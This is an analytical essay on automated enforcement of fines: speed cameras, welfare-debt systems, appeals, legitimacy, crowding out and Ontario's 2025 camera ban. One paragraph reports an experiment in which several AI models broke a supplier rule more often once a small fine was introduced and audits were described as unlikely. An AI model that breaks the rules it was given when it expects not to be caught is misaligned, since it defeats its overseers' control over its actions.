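Suspending the penalty during an appeal would have helped most in Australia and Michigan, where the state took money from people who were still trying to find out what they had done. The delay would probably weaken deterrence only slightly, since late speeding tickets slowed drivers in Říčany as much as prompt ones did. The greater difficulty is the number of appeals. In Athens, drivers objected to 17 per cent of the confirmed citations, and 88 per cent of those objections failed. At that rate, a system that issued 100,000 fines a year would have to handle 17,000 objections. Fresno's experience suggests what happens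 when an office cannot keep up.

Appeals are also more useful for finding errors if whoever runs the system sees the results. An authority could publish the share of appeals that succeed for each camera and type of offence, and halt automatic penalties when that share passed a preset limit. It could also check a random sample of unchallenged fines, since many innocent people never appeal.

Compensation helps to restore the incentive to comply. If a compliant person who suffers a wrongful sanction *s* later receives *c*, complying costs *q(s − c)* on average, and the person breaks the rule when

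*b > ps − q(s − c)*

When the compensation covers the whole loss, the last term disappears and the rule reduces to Becker's. Rizzolli and Stanca cite work by Fon and Schäfer that reaches a similar conclusion about state liability for wrongful convictions. Compensation has this effect only if people expect it and receive it without a lawsuit. Robodebt's compensation took ten years to arrive, so it cannot have influenced anyone's decision in 2016. Paying for errors also gives an authority a financial reason to avoid them, which matters when the authority keeps the revenue from fines.

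Correcting wrongful penalties quickly may also protect people, since experiments on learned helplessness suggest that penalties do the most damage when nothing can stop them.

### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors. Under both, national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, so a parliament can let a machine issue speeding fines. Under the police directive, those safeguards must include at least the right to have a person intervene.

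The word "solely" raises the problem of deference again, since the rule might not apply if an official approves every decision the software makes. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in a 2023 case about credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning suggests that an officer's signature on every fine is not enough to avoid the rule if the officer nearly always follows the software, though this is untested in enforcement.

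The right would have been most useful against a system like MiDAS, which found fraud in cases no person had considered. It offers much less protection in a case like the Dutch one, where officials took part and the harm came from the law as they and the courts interpreted it.

### Human enforcers also make mistakes

Defenders of automation reply that human enforcers make mistakes too. Engstrom reports that some American judges who decide disability claims grant about 10 per cent of them and others about 90 per cent. Differences between their cases could explain part of that gap, but it is wide enough to mean that many results depend on who hears the claim. The Social Security Administration, which is responsible for these claims, has built software that checks the judges' draft decisions and flags likely errors. Engstrom also notes that if police could not use data to decide where to patrol,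 they would rely on hunches, which can be worse.

The reply is more convincing about error rates than about the number of errors. If police officers issue 2,000 fines a year and 5 per cent are wrong, they wrongly punish 100 people. The camera system from the first example issues 108,900 fines, of which 9,900 are wrong, although the system wrongly flags only one lawful act in a thousand. Automation can make each judgement more accurate and still lead to far more innocent people being punished, because it checks everybody.

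Robodebt also applied a single wrong formula to hundreds of thousands of people, whereas a careless officer affects the people on one beat. But because the formula was the same for everyone, the government could later identify and repay them, which nobody could do for all the drivers one officer had misjudged over a career. A fair comparison would give officers and software the same random sample of cases and have a careful panel establish what had happened in each.

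## Legitimacy and the willingness to comply

Even if such a comparison showed software makes fewer mistakes than officers, drivers might still consider it less fair. Tom Tyler, the social psychologist who ranked certainty above severity, has argued for decades that perceived fairness affects how many people break the law as well as what they think of the police. In his theory, people obey mainly because they believe the authorities have a right to make and enforce rules. He calls this belief legitimacy, and Becker's choice rule does not include it as a separate factor.

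### Fair procedure and obedience

According to Tyler, legitimacy depends on how authorities use their power, not on whether a person wins or loses. Researchers call the perceived fairness of this process procedural justice and usually divide it into four elements. People have voice if they can state their case before the decision. Authorities show neutrality if they apply the rules consistently and without bias, respect if they treat people with courtesy and dignity, and trustworthy motives if people believe the authorities care about their welfare. An officer covers all four by asking a driver whether there was an emergency, politely explaining the danger and writing the same ticket as for anyone else.

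Tyler's best-known evidence comes from his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), for which researchers interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and about half of them again a year later. The residents reported how often they broke laws against offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported fewer offences, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught. A review by Tyler and co-authors (2015) concluded that legitimacy influences compliance and cooperation at least as much as worry about punishment does.

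These comparisons come from places where most offenders go unpunished. Hardly anyone in Chicago can have expected to be fined every time they littered, so the interviews do not show whether legitimacy would still matter more than fear of punishment if people did expect that.

### Whether fair treatment causes obedience

Most of these studies survey people once about how the police behave, whether the police are legitimate and how often the respondents break the law. Nagin and Telep found in 2017, and again in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), that such studies do not establish that fair treatment reduces crime. Trinkner and co-authors explain that these correlations cannot show which factor causes the other. Frequent offenders may meet the police more often and in tenser circumstances, and think worse of them as a result. A strict upbringing could also make someone both respect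 the police and obey the law.

The theory has less support from studies that follow people over time. A pooled analysis of 64 studies found that fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance tend to go together, but the direct link between fair treatment and compliance was fairly weak overall and did not appear in the studies that followed the same people over time. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* leaves open whether fair policing makes young offenders see the police as more legitimate.

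Experiments have had mixed results. In Queensland, officers at randomly chosen breath-test operations followed a script to explain the test, thank drivers and invite questions. These drivers more often said that their views on drink-driving had changed. A similar trial in Scotland did not improve trust or legitimacy, possibly because officers did not carry it out as planned. In Turkey, drivers stopped for speeding liked the fairer encounter but thought no better of the traffic police in general. All three trials relied on what drivers said rather than on their later offences.

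Weisburd and colleagues gave some officers 40 hours of training in procedural justice and sent them to half of 120 high-crime places in three American cities, while officers without this training patrolled the rest. Crime fell by 14 per cent in the places with trained officers relative to the others, but residents in the two groups of places did not differ significantly in how legitimate they thought the police were. The fall in crime may therefore have had nothing to do with legitimacy, although Tyler cites the trial as evidence that police can cut crime and gain legitimacy at the same time.

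People who trust the police more may still comply less. Alston and Owens (2023), in *Does Black and Blue Matter?*, asked Americans to imagine driving through a real but unnamed city with a 45-mile-an-hour limit. Participants had a financial reason to drive fast but risked a fine, with odds based on the city's actual ticketing. White participants trusted the police more, yet they chose an average speed of 49 miles an hour, compared with 46 for Black participants. Black participants thought a ticket more likely at all but the highest speeds. The expected fines could not explain the whole gap, and Alston and Owens suggest that Black participants also dreaded the encounter with an officer. If so, replacing officers with cameras would remove one reason Black drivers keep to the limit, along with a fear they feel even when they obey the law.

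### Cameras and the four elements

A camera that applies the same threshold to every car should do well on neutrality. In an Australian survey described in *Camera or cop* (Truelove, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), drivers who saw speed cameras as neutral reported speeding less often, while the other three elements of procedural justice made no significant difference.

Many British drivers, however, found speed cameras too neutral. For *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, Wells (2008) held focus groups with 29 drivers, read online forums and observed 20 sessions of a speed awareness course. Drivers wanted an officer who would use discretion, listening to them, weighing the circumstances and charging only those who were dangerous. Offenders have an interest in leniency, so their complaints do not prove that discretion is fairer, but they do show that equal treatment alone did not make the system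 feel fair.

Drivers who are fined by post largely lose voice, the chance to give their side. Truelove and colleagues interviewed 26 Queensland police officers, who said they ask drivers about emergencies before ticketing them for phone use. One called a camera image "a snapshot of life" because nobody can ask the driver for a reason. Yet several officers said they never let drivers off with a warning for phone use, so most drivers stopped at the roadside can explain themselves but still get the same fine.

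The researchers also asked 292 Australian drivers to imagine being fined for phone use by an officer and by a camera, and to rate both fines. In the table, the gap is the average difference between each driver's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Gaps between 0.2 and 0.5 count as small to moderate.

| What drivers rated | Higher rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Police | 0.22 |
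| Being listened to | Police | 0.30 |
| Respect | Police | 0.34 |
| Politeness | Police | 0.32 |
| Confidence in the decision | Police | 0.30 |
| Chance to give their views | No clear difference | – |
| Trustworthy motives | No clear difference | – |

Drivers thus expected as much chance to give their views under a camera system as with police, perhaps because they can contest a fine, but they doubted that anyone would listen. The gaps were modest. Average fairness on a five-point scale was high for both, at 4.12 for police and 3.87 for cameras. Participants were recruited mainly through social media and a university. They had received only nine fines for phone use between them, six from police and three from cameras, so their answers are mostly guesses about an experience they had not had.

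A mailed notice can provide some of the explanation that a camera cannot. In 2017, Queensland researchers randomly assigned batches of camera speeding notices, covering 16,155 drivers, so that about half came with an extra letter. The letter gave the number of people killed and injured in speed-related crashes and explained how the authorities set speed limits and spend the money from fines. Over the next year, drivers aged 25 and over who got the letter were 11 per cent less likely to receive another speeding fine than those who got only the notice. The letter had no detectable effect on younger drivers or on other traffic offences.

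The trial is rare evidence that the way an automated penalty is delivered affects later behaviour. But the letter also reminded drivers that speeding kills, and the researchers did not measure whether drivers thought it fair, so the trial cannot separate the effect of perceived fairness from that of the reminder. The letter also did not increase drivers' voice, since it gave them no new way to reply.

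### Black Americans' views of traffic cameras

People who expect unfair treatment from police officers may prefer a machine. In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Miller and Keiser (2021) gave 116 Black and 278 White Americans a fictional news story about a dangerous junction where the local government would either post police or install a red-light camera. Half of the versions included a photograph of two Black officers, and the other half included a photograph of two White officers.

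According to a summary by Université Laval, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, 59 per cent of Black respondents preferred the camera when shown photographs of White officers, and 43 per cent when shown Black officers. Of those shown White officers, 36 per cent ranked the chance of a search among the two most important factors in judging fairness, compared with 16 per cent of those shown Black officers. The photographs made no significant difference to White respondents. The percentages are imprecise because only about 58 Black respondents saw each photograph, but they suggest that the camera's appeal to Black respondents depends on the race of the officers it would replace.

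Residents of Boston's Black communities gave a similar reason in focus groups led by Lindiwe Rennert. Planetizen's *Study Assesses Attitudes on Traffic Cameras in Boston's Black Communities* quotes her main conclusion as "cameras don't have guns". Participants also worried that cameras would add surveillance and continue past discrimination.

The worry about discrimination is reasonable, because a camera can treat every car alike and still be placed where it burdens one group more than another. Gipson Rankin and Moses (2024), in *Automated Stategraft*, argue that American traffic cameras take a disproportionate amount of money from Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Neutrality therefore has to cover where cameras are placed and which offences they enforce, as well as how each image is read.

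### AI in the place of a judge or official

Courts and agencies make decisions that call for more judgement than the simple rules traffic cameras apply, and people usually rate machines as less fair at making them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found this gap in two experiments. It narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing or when its decisions were easier to interpret. People rated human judges as fairer more because they believed humans decide accurately and thoroughly than because of doubts about having had a chance to speak, so the gap might shrink as the public comes to see AI as accurate.

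Giving reasons also makes automated decisions seem fairer. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), a working paper that became a journal article in 2026, Henning and Langenbach asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge decisions made by either an official or an automated system about a refugee's transfer, a day-care place and a university application. Some participants saw only the outcome or a bare statement that it followed the regulations, while others read how the criteria applied to the particular case. These individual reasons made both kinds of decision seem fairer, but they helped the automated ones more, which largely closed the gap in perceived fairness. A speed camera notice with a photograph and the recorded speed already partly explains the individual decision, though the experiment did not cover penalties.

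Newer experiments on punishment don't all favour humans:

- In an online experiment from 2026 with 264 participants, people rated legal decisions by an AI judge as less fair than those by a human, but rated decisions by a human and an AI together about as highly as human ones.
- Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2025), in *Perceptions of Justice*, gave 209 people a short account of a sentence for leaving dog waste or for starting a wildfire. People thought the dog-waste penalty would deter others more if an AI program had chosen it. The wildfire sentence showed no such difference, and fairness ratings were about the same for both kinds of judge.
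- In a laboratory game, players who gave too little to a common pot could choose who punished them. Serious violators preferred a computer to a person when they did not know how severe the penalty would be.

Players in the game also rated penalties from a computer and from a person as about equally fair, except when the person was free to choose between two penalties and picked the milder one. Players thought that was fairer than the same mild penalty from a computer. People seem to value mercy from somebody who could have been harsher, and a system without discretion cannot offer that.

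*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority group did.

### When a fine becomes a price

Legitimacy, conscience and consideration for others are motives for obeying that do not depend on punishment. Some psychologists and economists believe that a sanction can weaken such motives, an effect known as crowding out. The standard example is a field experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to stay with the children. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) for arriving more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness at those centres roughly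 doubled. When the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed at the higher level.

A small change to the choice rule shows how this could happen. Let *m* be what breaking the rule costs a person in guilt or self-respect, and let *d* be the amount by which a sanction reduces that cost. The person breaks the rule when

*b > (m − d) + ps*

so the sanction improves compliance only if *ps* is larger than *d*. Suppose that a parent values an extra quarter of an hour at 15 shekels and would feel guilt worth 20 shekels. Without a fine, the parent comes on time. If a certain fine of 10 shekels makes the guilt disappear, being late costs only 10 and the parent comes late. A fine of 30 shekels would bring the parent back on time. If the centre then drops the fine and the guilt does not return, the parent is late again. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce what happened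 in Haifa.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre might do if they were often late, and some may have feared losing their child's place. They learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was mild. If so, the fine lowered the perceived severity of punishment, and ordinary deterrence theory explains the result.

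Tyler cites a later test by Katrin Schmelz, who surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in 2020 about measures against Covid-19. Many said they would be more willing to go along with a measure if it was voluntary than if the government enforced it. This was common for vaccination and a contact-tracing app but rare for masks, and it was less common among people who trusted the government.

Okamoto and colleagues looked for the effect in AI models, using their test of whether models recommend the certified suppliers that a rule requires. Five of the twelve models obeyed every time with or without the fine. With the fine, four complied slightly less and three much less, including Google's Gemma 4, which fell from 100 to 48 per cent. But the instructions also described audits as unlikely, so the models may simply have responded to a low chance of punishment.

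Automated fines for traffic and water offences have shown no clear sign of crowding out. Fresno's fines reduced watering on forbidden nights, and ticketed drivers in Říčany mostly slowed to below the legal limit, which suggests they did not see the fine as buying the right to speed. In both places the offence already carried a fine before enforcement was automated, whereas the Haifa centres put a price on something that had been a matter of courtesy. The risk of crowding out is therefore probably greatest where AI makes it possible to fine people for small lapses that nobody penalised before. It also grows as fines get smaller, because a 10-cent charge looks much more like a price than a $100 ticket does.

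### Whether legitimacy matters when almost everyone is caught

Legitimacy may not affect compliance if every violation brings a penalty larger than the gain, since people who resent the system would then obey it as reliably as those who respect it. Danish taxpayers hardly ever evaded tax on income that third parties reported, though probably not all of them respected the tax authority. Tyler agrees that authorities with power and surveillance can get immediate compliance, but he writes that they must then keep up the surveillance indefinitely, because it has not built any legitimacy. The rise in speeding after Scottsdale switched off its cameras is consistent with this.

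Certain enforcement might even make people more willing to comply. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) argues that law-abiding people become less willing to follow a rule when they see many others getting away with breaking it, and refers to an experiment he and Pieter Desmet ran on this. If AI closes that enforcement gap, honest people no longer feel foolish for obeying. Engel also warns that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build, so widely reported mistakes could make people less willing to comply.

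The main argument on the other side is that no system watches everything. Suppose that people break rules on 20 per cent of occasions, and that automated enforcement cuts this to 2 per cent where it can see. If it also makes people resentful enough to offend more elsewhere, the gain can vanish. With *w* as the share of occasions under watch, the rise in offending elsewhere that would cancel the gain is

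*18 × w ÷ (1 − w)* percentage points

| Share of occasions under watch | Rise elsewhere that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points |
| 50% | 18 points |
| 90% | 162 points, which is impossible |

Legitimacy therefore matters most for partial systems, and all existing systems are partial. The little evidence available does not show such a backlash, since ticketed drivers in Říčany did not appear to speed up elsewhere. But that study covered only speeding and did not test whether a disliked system makes people less honest in other parts of life, such as on a tax return. That loss of honesty could be large, because Danes declared more than half of the income that no third party reported, although fear of an audit must explain some of that.

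Investigators also need help that cameras cannot supply. According to Tyler, people who see the authorities as legitimate are more willing to report crimes, identify suspects and serve on juries. Even with speed cameras, the authorities often depend on the car's owner to say who was driving. The evidence linking legitimacy to cooperation comes mostly from surveys, so Nagin and Telep's objection applies here too. No study has measured whether people become less willing to act as witnesses after a city automates its fines.

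There is firmer evidence that a system needs public tolerance to survive, since Fresno's council halted its automated fines after residents complained. Opinion can shift with the reason officials give. Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* reports a survey of 1,468 American adults in which support for cameras was 57 per cent, but 71 per cent among people who first read that cameras could reduce racial bias in traffic stops. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition*, the academic paper on the survey, estimates that the message multiplied the odds of support by 1.88, with a margin of error from 1.11 to 3.18.

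The same line of research also tested a message about motives. Streetsblog's *Four Ways to Build a Better Automated Enforcement Program* reports that people were two and a half times as likely to support cameras after reading that the purpose was safety, that revenue falls over time and that politicians cannot use cameras to raise more money. The last claim is doubtful, because higher fines raised revenue in Říčany. If a city won support this way and then raised its fines, residents would have good reason to distrust its next explanation.

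If officials do not depend on voters, public dislike may not end the system. Those officials would have less reason to care about legitimacy, and that reason would weaken further as they became able to detect more offenses without the help of witnesses.

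## How rules change when they are fully enforced

Public dislike of automated fines can lead officials to change the rule as well as its enforcement. Fresno's council, for example, stopped its fines and also allowed more hours for watering. Scholars disagree about whether near-certain enforcement usually improves rules in this way. Some think that laws keep up with society only if people can sometimes break them without punishment. An older view is that strict enforcement is the quickest way to get rid of a bad law, because everybody feels its effects.

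### What patchy enforcement does for the law

Police and prosecutors have always used discretion to ignore some violations or treat them leniently. In most countries, prosecutors can decide whether to pursue a case at all, according to *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023). This spares people from punishment that would serve no purpose, such as a fine for crossing an empty street against the lights in the middle of the night. It also lets police and prosecutors accept good excuses. In an example from Custers, a driver who speeds past a camera because his wife's waters have just broken has to ask a court to cancel the fine.

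Legislators have come to rely on lenient enforcement. Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws on the unspoken assumption that enforcement would take time and money. On a commute they recorded, an automated system could have issued more than 500 tickets in an hour, although police used no more than two cars to watch the route on any day.

Patchy enforcement also lets outdated rules lapse in practice before anyone repeals them. According to Custers, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and about a dozen, including Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, later abolished them. Police and prosecutors could quietly let these laws lapse by giving them no priority. With an automated system, somebody would have to decide openly to switch off enforcement, which is more honest but politically harder. However, when a law lapses quietly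 and stays on the books, an official can revive it against somebody they dislike.

When many people break a rule and nothing bad happens, this can show that the rule is unnecessary and give legislators a reason to reconsider it. American drivers widely ignored the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour that Congress introduced in 1974, and Congress repealed it in 1995.

### The argument that perfect enforcement blocks change

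Custers explains the danger of perfect enforcement by comparing law with evolution. Small differences in DNA give a species variation, and natural selection favours the variants that suit their environment. In law, violations, lenient officers and unusual court decisions supply the variation, and legislators and judges select from it. A legal system survives, in this analogy, if it keeps public support. Perfect enforcement removes the variation, so the law stays the same while society changes, and people gradually stop seeing the law as fair.

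He acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Most mutations are harmful and so are most violations, and evolution favours whatever fits, which need not be good. Another weakness is that law can vary without anyone breaking it. Towns and countries have different rules and can copy one another, and a government can try a new rule in one region first. Perfect enforcement would leave these sources of variation intact unless the same rule applied everywhere.

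The legal philosopher Klaus Günther (2026) is more concerned with what perfect enforcement does to citizens. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, he criticises two ideals that AI seems to bring within reach, one of which is a law so precise that it tells each person exactly what to do in each situation. He quotes the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett's example of a driver with twelve years of experience who receives a personal speed limit of 51.2 miles an hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Citizens who each receive their own instructions would not know what the state demands of others, so they could hardly unite against an unfair rule.

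The other ideal is a society in which nobody deviates. Günther fears that people who never have to decide whether to obey will lose the habit of moral judgement, and with it the ability to criticise their laws. He treats technical control as a matter of degree, and thinks it would be hard to object to a chip that slows a car to the legal limit.

Nobody has measured whether judgement weakens in this way, and taxation gives a reason to doubt that it does. Most workers can hardly evade tax on their wages, yet people still argue about tax rates at every election. Near-perfect enforcement of one rule does not seem to stop people criticising it. Enforcement that covered most of daily life, as Günther imagines, might stop them, but no existing system comes close to that.

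None of these scholars thinks that citizens should have a right to break the law. Custers calls such a right an oxymoron, because rules are pointless if people can choose which ones apply to them. He writes that any such right would belong to enforcement officers, as a right not to enforce. He cites a campaign to ban traffic cameras in Iowa, whose supporters argued that speeders should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with it. Custers proposes relying on officials' judgement rather than on luck. An officer could depart from a rule after recording the reason, an approach called comply or explain, and technology could help check that officers do this consistently.

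Hartzog and colleagues propose more generally that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should keep another stage slow and run by people. For example, people should review what machines flag and hear appeals against penalties that machines issue. Hartzog and colleagues would also allow some countermeasures, such as masks against facial recognition.

Police discretion can do serious harm. Officers who can let some people off can also single others out, and the law professor Elizabeth Joh has written that repeated stops based on race demoralise individuals and alienate whole communities. Discretion can also fail victims. For much of the twentieth century, police in many countries treated violence between spouses as a private matter and made no arrest.

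### Same-sex relationships and marijuana

*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney on Schneier on Security, gives two examples of how unpunished violations change the law. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were at first illegal and immoral in most people's eyes, then morally acceptable but still illegal, and finally legal. Schneier and Penney argue that these changes required a counterculture that could experiment and show that morality can change, and that AI surveillance would prevent such experiments.

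The history only partly supports them, because the final steps were public. In 1998 police in Houston, Texas, responded to a false report of an armed man, entered John Lawrence's flat and arrested him and another man under a state law against gay sex. The two men appealed, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down the Texas law and the similar laws that remained in other states. The court noted that states rarely enforced these laws against adults in private, and it cited a 1981 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights against a ban in Northern Ireland. The arrests allowed the men to challenge the law, and litigation and change abroad helped them win.

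Marijuana law reform also happened mostly in the open. A club in San Francisco sold marijuana to people with AIDS and other illnesses before California's voters approved medical use in 1996. Voters in Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use in 2012, while American police were still making hundreds of thousands of marijuana arrests a year.

However, a court case brought too early can fail. In 1986, the Supreme Court had upheld a similar law in Georgia after an arrest there. In the seventeen years between the two decisions, many more gay Americans came out to their families and colleagues, and public opinion became more favourable. If the authorities had punished every couple during those years, far fewer people could have risked coming out, and the second case might have failed too.

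Undetected violations therefore seem to have mattered most early on, when people needed to find one another and live fairly normal lives before they could campaign. Nobody can test this historical judgement, and both examples are reforms that succeeded. But it suggests that perfect enforcement most endangers groups that are still too small or too frightened to protest.

### Why strict enforcement might get bad rules repealed

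US President Ulysses S. Grant argued the opposite in his 1869 inaugural address, saying he knew no method of getting bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". When police catch only a few offenders, most people can break a bad rule at little risk and have no reason to campaign against it. Full enforcement ends this situation, which Van Doren calls optimal hypocrisy, because voters who had ignored the rule start to receive fines and complain.

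Legislators can respond to complaints without repealing the rule. They can reduce the penalty, particularly if an earlier government set it high because it caught few offenders, or they can end the enforcement and keep the rule. The second option lets them satisfy angry voters without defending the banned behaviour. The government of the Canadian province of Ontario chose it in 2025.

### Ontario's ban on speed cameras

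Ontario passed a law in 2017 that allowed its towns and cities to use speed cameras near schools and in other designated safety zones. Premier Doug Ford's government finalised the legislation in 2019 (Oliver, 2025, *Doug Ford vs. speed cameras*). More than 40 municipalities installed over 700 cameras (Government of Ontario, *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*). Toronto started with 50 mobile cameras in January 2020 and had 150 by early 2025.

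The cameras reduced speeding. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* summarises a study of 250 school zones between July 2020 and December 2022 by the Toronto children's hospital and a university. The share of vehicles speeding fell by 45 per cent while a camera was present, and the number going at least 20 km/h over the limit fell by 88 per cent. Speeding returned to its earlier level after the camera left. The pandemic changed traffic during the study, but the researchers thought the cameras were the main cause of the reductions, partly because the results held across a range of traffic conditions. They did not measure injuries.

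The fines attracted more attention. Barrie 360 reports that Toronto issued about C$40 million in camera fines in 2024 and more than C$45 million in the first nine months of 2025. One camera on Parkside Drive, where the limit is 40 km/h, issued over 70,000 tickets worth C$7.5 million. Vandals cut it down several times. Journalists found that cameras had caught vehicles registered to Premier Doug Ford's ministers more than 20 times in three years.

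In September 2025 Ford announced that he would ban the cameras. He called them a "cash grab" that made life more expensive "by sending speeding tickets to drivers weeks after the fact" (CP24, 2025). The delay is a weak argument for a ban, since late tickets slowed drivers in Říčany as much as prompt ones. Western Standard reports that the province's police association supported the ban because officers can exercise discretion, and that the mayors of Kitchener and Barrie said the cameras had eroded public trust. On the other side, 22 mayors and municipal officials cited the 45 per cent reduction in a letter to the province (The Pointer, *Feeling the need for speed*, 2026). The legislature passed the ban, which took effect on 14 November 2025.

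The city then measured speeds for three days at a time at its former camera sites and compared them with the cameras' records. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) gives results for 104 sites. The table adds up these results for each speed limit.

| Speed limit | Sites | Vehicles over the limit, with cameras | Vehicles over the limit, after the ban | At least 11 km/h over, with cameras | At least 11 km/h over, after the ban |
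|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 37.5% | 71.1% | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 40 km/h | 53 | 19.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 15.9% | 41.5% | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| All | 104 | 20.4% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

The share of speeding vehicles more than doubled without the cameras, which means it had been 53 per cent lower with them, close to the hospital's estimate. The city had no comparison group of streets that never had cameras, but CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) reports that speeds rose at 101 of the 104 sites, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The pattern was the same in other cities, including Ottawa, where compliance at former camera sites fell from 87 to 41 per cent within three months (Helmer, *Ottawa speed cameras are gone, and now speeders are back*, 2026).

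The headline increase of nearly 400 per cent was in the share of drivers going at least 16 km/h over the limit, which rose from 0.6 to 2.9 per cent. Toronto's mayor, Olivia Chow, later described it as a 400 per cent increase in speeds, but the speed that 85 per cent of vehicles stay below rose by an average of only 4.8 km/h. This is less than half of the 10.7 km/h fall that the hospital study found when the cameras were installed, so either some of the slowing has lasted or the two studies differ in ways that nobody has yet explained.

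The effect on deaths is unclear. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions between December 2025 and May 2026, compared with 17, 21, 16 and 25 in the same months of the previous four years. The city warns that such numbers fluctuate and that it needs longer periods to judge the effect. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site.

Ontario replaced the cameras with a C$210 million fund for traffic-calming measures such as speed bumps. Speed bumps do not bring back discretion, because they slow even drivers with a good excuse. Choghri (2026), in *Toronto streets 'significantly' more dangerous one year after speed camera ban*, reports Chow's objection that the city cannot put bumps on main roads because fire engines and ambulances have to drive fast there.

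The speed limits did not change, and 71 per cent of vehicles now break the limit at the 30 km/h sites. The limit may be too low for those streets, or the streets may be so wide and straight that people drive dangerously fast near schools. Custers wants legislators to notice this kind of signal, but the political argument was about cameras and revenue rather than the right speed.

### Who bears the rule

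Grant's argument works best for rules that burden many people. Suppose that in a city of a million adults, 400,000 people break one rule and 10,000 break another. If the police catch and punish one offender in a hundred each year, they punish 4,000 people under the first rule and 100 under the second. If machines catch everyone, the numbers rise to 400,000 and 10,000, but only the first group is large enough to decide an election. The other 99 per cent of voters are never punished under the second rule, and many of them may approve of it.

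Racial segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa show how long a strictly enforced rule can last when its victims lack political power. Custers notes that the procedures for changing such laws were as unfair as the laws themselves, and that it often took civil disobedience before the victims could join the negotiations. He adds that unfair laws need more enforcement, at higher cost, because more people resist them. Automation lowers that cost, and so weakens one of the pressures that helped to end such laws.

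Ontario's ban on speed cameras followed the preferences of the governing party's voters and not those of the public as a whole. Most adults there drive, but most did not want the cameras gone. Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025) surveyed 853 people shortly after the ban took effect, and 49 per cent called it the wrong move while 38 per cent called it the right one. Among people who had voted for the governing party, 60 per cent supported it. Choghri reports that a poll a year later found that two thirds of Torontonians wanted more cameras.

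A small group can also get a rule changed if it has money or organisation. In Fresno, people in wealthy areas were among those who complained most. Small groups without these advantages may still win in court, as gay Americans did in 2003, if a constitution protects them and the judges are independent. Full enforcement is therefore likely to lead to revision when a rule burdens people the government needs, and much less likely when it burdens a poor or unpopular minority. Breaking the rule undetected may be the only relief such a minority has while it builds support.

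### Keeping rules open to revision

A government can keep some of the benefits of patchy enforcement by building them into an automated system. The simplest method is a tolerance margin, which removes trivial cases and some measurement errors. Many red-light cameras ignore cars that enter a junction within 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of the light turning red, and Říčany's cameras ignored drivers less than 14 km/h over the limit. Hartzog and colleagues ask who should choose the margin and on what principle, since an official who sets it privately has in effect rewritten the law. If drivers learn the margin, they may treat it as the real limit. Margins also work only for rules that people can break by a little, so one would not have helped couples whom the law forbade to have sex at all.

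Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule, because it lapses unless they renew it. Custers reports that Dutch laws change every five years on average and that those eventually abolished last about 25 years, so a term of five to ten years would not be unusually short. But legislators can renew a rule without much thought. The US Congress repeatedly extended expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 before it let some of them lapse in 2020. A good rule may also lapse because legislators are deadlocked over something else. They could reduce that risk by putting the expiry date on the permission to enforce the rule automatically, so that the rule itself survives and police officers can still apply it.

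Published violation data would let voters see how often and where people break each rule, but Ontario's experience shows how easily a government can ignore or withhold such information. Ford dismissed Toronto's figures as "hogwash". In late April 2026, the province exempted documents held by ministers' offices from its freedom of information law (Penrose, 2026, *Ontario's new freedom of information restrictions 'reduce transparency by half'*). Global News' *Transparency law changes block release of Ford government speed cameras studies* reports that the changes kept the public from seeing speed camera studies held by the government.

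A deeper problem is that successful deterrence hides whether people support a rule. If fines are large and certain enough, almost nobody breaks even a rule that everyone hates, so the data look the same as for a rule that everyone supports. An authority could recover this information by suspending penalties at a few randomly chosen sites while continuing to measure compliance, much as Brampton, a city near Toronto, now uses its former enforcement cameras only to collect data. This would be reasonable for parking or garden watering, but less so outside a school, where extra speeding could kill a child. It would also show only what people do, so a government would still have to ask them why.

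The last method is to require a review of a rule when sanctions surge, for example if the number of fines doubles within a year or more than a tenth of the population receives one. This would have caught Fresno's problem early. But a surge may only reflect more enforcement. Toronto's fines per month rose by about half in 2025 while the number of cameras doubled, so the average camera probably issued fewer fines than before. A review would have to account for this by comparing fines per camera or per passing car.

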